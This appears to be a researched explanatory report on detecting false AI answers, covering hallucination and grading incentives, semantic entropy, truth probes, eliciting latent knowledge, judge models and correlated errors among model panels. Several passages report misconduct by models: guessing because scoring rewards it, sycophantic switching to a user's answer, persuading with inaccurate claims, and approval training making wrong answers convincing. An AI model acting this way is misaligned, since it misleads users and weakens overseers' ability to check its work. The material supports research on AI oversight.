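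It isn't surprising that the signal transfers poorly to other kinds of question, because training rewards the use of any feature that goes with right answers in the training set. For trivia, that might be how famous the people in the question are, which doesn't help in judging a computer program. The signal may also mostly measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than anything specific to the model being tested. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. By Wang's argument, someone who has fitted a confidence signal to one kind of question can't find out that it fails on another kind without some labeled examples of that kind.

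### Why training and grading reward guesses

If models have a usable sense of what they don't know, it is puzzling that they so often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

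Part of the explanation concerns the base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones in a list that contains equal numbers of both. Any language model can attempt this second task, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can accept the statements whose probability is above a certain threshold. They prove that

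error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For birthdays the ratio is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary training keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. If nothing in the training text indicates someone's birthday, no classifier can recognise the right date, so a well-calibrated base model has to make mistakes when it generates one. This holds even if every sentence it learned from was true.

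The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many mistakes to expect. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 insects and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, there is about a 20% chance that the next insect will be a new species. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear at all. Capital cities appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong.

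The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. It isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts with how often those texts occur. But a system without that kind of calibration can still be right about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

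Developers could in principle train the guessing out of base models, and they have reduced it. But they also select models by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model gains by guessing even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

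The remedy proposed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2.

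This can also measure overconfidence from what a model does rather than from the number it states. Kalai and colleagues tried equivalent rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty. The test can't distinguish a model that misjudges its chances of being right from one that judges them well but fails to act on the rule, though the difference matters little to someone reading the answers.

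The probabilities inside models have a similar fault. Wang found that Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025, got between 3.9% and 25% of questions wrong on five tests. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only slightly below its error rate on each test, ranging from 3.8 to 22.2 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was at least 97% on every test, while its accuracy ranged from 75% to 96%. The same study reports a 100% error rate for another model, Llama 4 Maverick, on a test with two options per question. That looks like a scoring fault, so Llama's calibration figures deserve little weight. Newer models may well be better calibrated.

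Several recent models do very well on questions about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Models classified between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (a small Llama model) of the invented species. Grading such a test takes no specialist knowledge, since every classification is wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), another test built on invented concepts, finds that models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones, where they fabricate most. Still, a model could get a perfect score on the species test by answering "NA" to everything, and recognising an unfamiliar name is easier than noticing that a familiar-looking answer is wrong.

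### Asking the same question again

A model that is making up a date tends to give a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three birthdays, so variation between answers may be another signal. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that researchers call this kind of error confabulation. The model lacks the knowledge to support an answer, so it produces arbitrary ones that vary between attempts.

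Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another model usually does the grouping, by judging whether each answer implies the other. If p is the share of answers (or of the model's probability) in a group, then

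semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

summed over the groups. Ten attempts that all give the same date have an entropy of 0. If nine give one date and one gives another, the entropy is about 0.33, and if all ten differ it is about 2.3. High entropy is a warning that the model is probably guessing.

Low entropy is much weaker evidence. If the textbooks a model learned from all wrongly blame an airborne toxin for a disease, it will name the toxin ten times out of ten, and its entropy will be zero. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such errors are. Models answered trivia questions several times and abstained whenever their answers disagreed. For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the share of wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 11.3%, so it was giving about half of its wrong answers consistently. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers fell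 from 14.8% to 2.1%, but the share of right answers also fell, from 79.9% to 58.4%.

The same researchers trained models to check themselves. Each model answered a question, answered a related question designed to test the first answer, and then tried the original question again. Using an answer key, the researchers kept only the examples in which consistency went with a right answer or inconsistency with a wrong one. Even with this help from the answer key, Gemma answered 10.0% of questions wrongly.

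High entropy can also mislead. Suppose a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, an example that Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues for a slightly different purpose. A model that picks a number at random will give many different answers, but most of them will be right because 74 of the 100 numbers are composite.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these signals depend on what a model outputs. Researchers can also read a model's internal states directly, as lists of numbers called activations, and these might indicate that an answer is false even when the model gives it.

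In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, described why a model's internal states are difficult to use. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally to predict the consequences of its actions, but people watching the footage would see a diamond. ARC asks how to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

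People can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two quite different reporters would do perfectly in that training. One translates what the system represents about the vault. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. They differ only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases people have either no label or a wrong one. This is a harder form of the two-worlds argument, because there are labels here, but only for questions that people can already answer.

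### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tries to avoid human labels altogether. Exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true, so the method looks for something in the model's activations that follows the same rule.

1. Take a yes/no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
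2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version, and the average "no" activations from every "no" version. This makes it harder to tell the versions apart merely by which word they contain.
4. Train a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Call the result p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version.
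5. Choose the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term penalises inconsistent answers, where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that meets this condition by giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" has a loss of 0 + 0.01. Giving 0.5 to both results in a loss of 0 + 0.25, and giving 0.9 to both results in 0.64 + 0.81.

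The method produced probes that were often more accurate than the models' answers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes this as evidence that models internally represent whether a statement is factual even when they answer incorrectly.

However, the loss doesn't change if p₊ and p₋ swap places. A probe that gives high numbers to true statements can therefore get the same loss as one that gives high numbers to false ones, and telling which one the method has found requires a few labels or some further assumption.

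A larger objection is that other properties besides truth are consistent in the required way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann point out that a probe could be tracking whether most people believe a statement. If most people believe a statement, most people don't believe its negation, so this property satisfies the loss as well as truth does. Such a probe would pass every test on common knowledge but fail when most people are mistaken, much like ARC's second reporter.

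Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved more generally that, for any way of sorting questions into two groups, a probe has a loss of zero if it gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" in one group and the reverse in the other, whatever the right answers are. The proof doesn't show whether a simple linear probe would find such a pattern in a real model, so they tested this. When they added the word "banana" to a random half of the questions and "shed" to the other half, the probes tended to sort questions by those words. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to sort them by her opinion.

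Language models plausibly contain features like Alice's opinion, because representing what a writer believes helps predict the text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer and simulate characters, and cites an earlier argument that they learn from their training text to group characters by whether they are truthful. If that is right, a model may represent many sets of beliefs, and a probe has no obvious way to pick out the model's own, if the model has any.

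### Whether labelled probes carry over

With labels, researchers can make sure that a probe separates truths from falsehoods in its training set, but it may have learned to detect something that only correlates with truth there. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier set of probes failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show where in a model this happens in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers through which Llama-3.1-8B processes text, using statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France".

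From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means that they ranked nearly every falsehood above nearly every truth. One would expect this if the probes had learned to detect whether the city and the country go together. By the middle layers, the same probes worked with or without the "not". Whether one concludes that the model represents truth in general could therefore depend on which layers one tests.

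Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became less reliable when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany or working out an arithmetic expression. This is a serious limitation because people can easily check simple facts without a probe. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct improved transfer between some factual tasks, but it also changed the probes, so the signal depends partly on the prompt.

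The most extensive evidence about transfer comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics). Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four. This is stronger evidence for a general representation of truth than earlier studies provided.

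The same probes almost completely failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first set, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. But a model might reasonably change its answer when the user claims to be a mathematician with a doctorate, so a probe that doesn't classify the new answer as a lie could be right.

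For the other set, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies, because the user now expected falsehoods. A probe for plain truth should rank this set backwards, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should rank it correctly. The probes scored 0.55, which fits neither prediction and suggests they had learned some mixture of features.

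When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one, so the activations contained the information that narrower training had failed to find. But pushing the model's activations along the general direction as it answered slightly reduced its preference for right answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. A model can evidently contain a general signal of truth without relying on it much to produce its answers.

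Further training can also change how well a probe carries over. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version, which was further trained to be an assistant. A probe that passed its tests on one version of a model may therefore need new tests, with new labels, on the next version.

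Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly how well a probe will transfer to a new kind of question by measuring how similar its direction is to that of a probe trained on that kind of question. But training the second probe requires labels for the new questions, and people don't have those labels when the questions are about a disease that nobody has explained or footage that may be fake.

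## Can a judge tell true answers from false ones by reading them?

Suppose the system that investigated the outbreak reports that 90 of the 120 patients, or 60%, drank from the well. A careful reader can see that this is wrong, because 90 is 75% of 120. The reader may also notice that two pages give different dates for the first case, or that the report never rules out the food stall beside the well. These faults are all visible in the text. But the report also states that a laboratory grew the bacterium from a water sample, and the reader can't check this from the text, because the sentence would read the same if the laboratory had found nothing or had never received any water.

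Someone who reads only an answer may also be unable to tell that it misreports its sources. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what people typically pay to build a second storey onto a house. The AI system found three relevant passages but replied that they gave no way to work out the cost. A language model that saw only this answer checked it three times and found no fault, since the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. When the same model also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

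The two-worlds argument applies to readers as well as to the model. If two situations produce the same text, even a skilled reader can't tell from the text which one produced it. Readers can also draw on what they already know, but this helped very little when Kumar and colleagues had three models look for errors in text written from source documents. Each model's score was the average of the share of flawed items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them.

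### Convincing without being right

A reader who can't check a claim may go by how convincing it is. In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions further than any group of humans, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 percentage points.

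Their advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, the number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Thirteen averages are too few to conclude much from that difference, but participants' ratings also suggest that they had trouble noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

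A reader told to check every claim might do better than these people, who were discussing politics rather than looking for mistakes. Persuasiveness is poor evidence that an answer is true, but it is also poor evidence that an answer is false, since some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Training a model on human approval can make people even worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They then approve 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of all its answers. Training that rewards approval can raise this figure by making more answers right, but also by making wrong answers more convincing. If raters come to approve 80% of the wrong answers, the approval rate rises to 86%, although the model is right no more often than before. The chance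 that an approved answer is right falls from 73% to 63%.

Kumar and colleagues measured a related harm without any training. A model wrote answers that had to meet certain requirements, then revised them in response to comments from a judge that had not seen the requirements. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. It met 87% when told to revise without comments, and 90% when given an accurate list of its failures. The researchers liken following the judge's comments to training a model against an imperfect reward model, a program that learns to predict how people will rate an answer.

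### Measuring a judge model

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. They usually justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with human experts, but agreement can be high even if the judge hasn't read the answers. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves 90 at random will agree with the experts about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

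Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for the random judge and 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that also approves 90 of those 100 answers, but agrees with the experts on 92, has a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56, a little over halfway between the two.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports agreement and kappa for 21 judge models. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers in which experts marked the better one or declared a tie, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% agreement. Chance can't explain all of the gap between those two figures, although the paper attributes the gap to it. If the three verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out the pairs that experts called ties,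 while kappa seems to include them, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

A judge's consistency does not show that it agrees with experts. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs of answers. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Most of the leading models had much less of this bias. Earlier studies found that judges preferred longer answers, but none of the 21 models here had more than a slight preference for them.

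Experts' preferences are only a loose guide to truth, so Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on correctness alone. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. They expected a model that can't answer a question consistently to struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and GPT-4o did barely better than guessing. Newer judges do much better. When Norman and colleagues ran the test in spring 2026, GPT-4o agreed with the answer key on 67% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed on 96%.

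These questions were hard for a model from 2024, but the newest models can probably answer most of them without help. Their scores as judges therefore don't show how well they can recognise a true answer by reading it when they would get the question wrong themselves.

### Judging what the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which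 the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong response and had to choose. In the other, it saw a single response and had to call it correct or incorrect. The judge worked with no reference answer, with an answer it had written itself, or with the expert's answer. Because the annotators had also graded the judge's own answers, the researchers could separate the questions it was able to answer from those it was not. GPT-4o's kappas were:

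| Reference shown | Choosing between two: could answer | Choosing between two: could not | Grading one: could answer | Grading one: could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o chose between two responses to a question it could answer, its own answer was nearly as useful a reference as the expert's. On questions it could not answer, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16, which is worse than with no reference at all. A judge that has worked out the wrong figure for a lease will approve responses with the same wrong figure and reject the right one. When GPT-4o graded one response at a time, its kappa was 0.13, which was indistinguishable from guessing. Grading one response is closer to what someone with a single answer needs.

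The expert's answer helped because it was correct, not because a human had written it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked almost as well. With a correct reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. But whoever supplies a correct reference already knows the answer. The judge saves a lot of work by applying that answer to many differently worded responses, but it doesn't discover which answer is true.

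All these judges date from 2024, but more recent work finds the same weakness, at least in the models it covers. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) report that judges in three languages tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Giving them one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally matched those of human annotators.

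A reference answer only helps if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. Half the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones. It typically erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with a judge's mistaken belief. GPT-5 followed the references far more consistently, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any set of questions.

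Following a reference helps a judge only if the reference is correct. A judge that had followed GPT-4's original references for MT-Bench would have repeated their mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges disregard a deliberately false reference and grade the response correctly. But a judge that does this is relying on its own knowledge again, and the table shows that this knowledge is of little use on questions the judge can't answer.

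### What an agreement rate leaves open

People often most want to grade the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out what can go wrong in that case.

Take 100 yes/no questions and use a judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge is right on 80 of them. Model A is right on the same 80 and on 5 more, and Model B is right on the same 80 and on 15 more. Both models agree with the judge on the 80. On the other 20 the judge is wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, a model can agree with it only by being wrong as well. Model A is wrong on 15 of these, so it scores 95. Model B is wrong on 5, so it scores 85. A perfect model would score 80 and come last. In general,

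score from the judge = judge's accuracy + (1 − model's accuracy)

so the better the model, the lower its score.

The reversal is complete only if there are two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. With more options, two wrong answers can differ, and real models sometimes miss questions that the judge gets right. Even so, when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which had 79% accuracy on the MMLU questions, to grade ten leading models of mid-2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

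A judge that reads a better model's reasoning might realise its own mistake, a possibility the proof doesn't allow for. This gives reading an advantage over comparing answers, but only if good arguments change the judge's mind more often than bad ones do.

A judge that marks each answer right or wrong can also misstate a model's overall score. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the judge's marks agree with the truth on 90. If all ten of the judge's mistakes are wrong answers that it approved, the model appears to score 80. If all ten are right answers that it rejected, the model appears to score 60. With five mistakes of each kind, the score is correct. So a judge with an agreement rate of r can bias a score by up to 1 − r in either direction, and the bias can differ from one model to the next. With 90% agreement, the order of two models is certain only if their true scores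 differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so ranking them with certainty would take agreement above 99%.

Actual bias can be much smaller than this. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade how completely four recent models recalled little-known facts, and compared its verdicts with those of three graduate annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators 92% of the time on average, which would allow a bias of nearly 8 points. In fact it scored all four models only slightly too high, by 1.4 points on average, and ranked them in the same order as the annotators did. But measuring this bias required human labels, and a high agreement rate alone would not have shown that the bias was small.

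### Correcting the verdicts with a few labels

If labels are needed anyway, it makes sense to combine a few of them with a large number of cheap verdicts. A method called prediction-powered inference does this:

estimated accuracy = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose a judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. Experts then label 200 more, chosen at random in the same way, and find 77% of them right. The judge approved 86% of those 200, so it was too generous by 9 points, and the corrected estimate for the system is 85 − 9 = 76%. This is lower than the 77% from the labels alone because the judge approved slightly more of the 200 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly better.

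On average, the correction removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. A bad judge can still add noise, so a refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the labels. With the best weight, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the labels alone.

How many labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that draws its labels at random and treats the judge as a black box can make each label worth more than

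1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited verdicts. Now take a model that is right on 90 of 100 answers, and three judges that all agree with the truth 90% of the time:

| The judge, on 10 wrong and 90 right answers | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth with its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects 5 wrong and 5 right answers | 0.20 | 125 |
| Rejects all 10 wrong and 10 right answers | 0.44 | 180 |

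The last judge catches every error, but half of its rejections are mistaken, so experts still have to find out how many of the rejected answers are wrong. If the model and this judge each make mistakes on a share e of the answers, then ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e), which approaches one half as mistakes become rarer but never reaches it. The general theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. In these cases, the judge's verdicts save at most half the expert labels.

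In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes/no verdicts usually saved less than half, and they saved more only when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead helped somewhat. The limit is looser when the judge is better than the model it grades. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the bound is 20 rather than 2.

### When checking is easier than answering

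A judge can be that much better if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Even when no such quick check exists, the judge can test a proposed solution, which may contain a step that the judge would not have thought of but can follow.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models, nearly all of them open models from 2024 and 2025, could judge answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning without reference answers. The judges recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong answers. Errors were harder to catch when stronger models had made them. A judge with a good record on last year's model may therefore miss a larger share of the errors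 made by this year's, even if the newer model makes fewer.

Judges were still useful for filtering. When GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the accuracy gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, a model three times its size, shrank by 76%. A powerful judge helped little more than a weak one when the model answering was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard.

A judge that can look things up can check an answer against outside evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length made it raise many more false alarms. Adding a correct reference summary to a news article also made the judge worse at checking other summaries of that article, perhaps because many different summaries can be accurate. References are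 safer for questions with a single right answer.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that grades an answer from memory if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it accepts the second verdict only if its confidence passes another threshold. Setting both thresholds suitably puts a formal cap on the risk that an accepted verdict is wrong. As with any confidence signal, the cap depends on labelled cases that resemble the new ones. After a search, the judge can establish only that a web page supports the claim about the laboratory. If the page is wrong, the judge will approve a false answer on what looks like good evidence.

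## Is agreement among answers evidence that they are true?

A town that doesn't trust one system's diagnosis can ask two more. If all three name the bacterium as the cause, their agreement is, under the right conditions, much better evidence than one answer. Agreement can also show how accurate each system is, with almost no labels.

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. Each judge is also as likely to be wrong when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q,

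agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a more useful rule:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A judge's edge is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the judge is right. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who decides by tossing a coin, and negative for one who is wrong more often than right.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. By the rule, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels the edges of B and C and leaves the square of A's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, B's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so the accuracies of A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, the other two edges are also negative, and the accuracies are 10%, 20%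 and 30%.

We can't tell from the agreement rates which of these solutions is correct, because reversing every answer from every judge leaves the rates unchanged. To choose between them, we have to assume that the judges do better than chance or check a few answers against labels. If the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, a unanimous verdict is right about 99% of the time (all three judges are right on 50.4% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.6%). If the accuracies are instead 10%, 20% and 30%, a unanimous verdict is right only about 1% of the time.

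*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what people can learn without labels if they know only how often each judge gives each grade, and not how the judges' errors are related. If a judge marks answers right or wrong, treats every model alike and approves right answers more often than wrong ones, the model with more approvals is the better one, though its true accuracy generally remains unknown. With three or more grades, even an unlimited number of verdicts may not show which of two models is better.

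The three-judge example depends most on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. If all three judges copy their answers from one source that is right 60% of the time, they always agree, every product of edges is 1, and the formula puts their accuracy at 100%. Adding a hundred more judges who copy the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, since their answers would also fit the formula perfectly. Partial dependence also distorts the estimate. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, each pair agrees on about 75% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

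### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although nobody has announced any connection between them. Some matching is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, but shared errors mislead anyone who relies on agreement, whatever their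 cause.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. It also found that judge models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. The judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Such a judge favors some models over others, so the ranking result of Vossler and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

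Shared errors remove most of the benefit of asking a panel of models instead of one. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On two similar sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

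Unanimity was still informative. When all nine models gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, well above the overall 72%. But independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Someone who treated the unanimous verdicts as nearly certain would expect no errors among the 319 of them, and there were 29. ("Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.)

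A common way to express this loss is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many similar judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6. The figure describes how much random error averaging removes. As Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out, it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be, and it doesn't mean that two or three judges could replace the panel.

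Hossain and colleagues compared panels that included leading models of mid-2026. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
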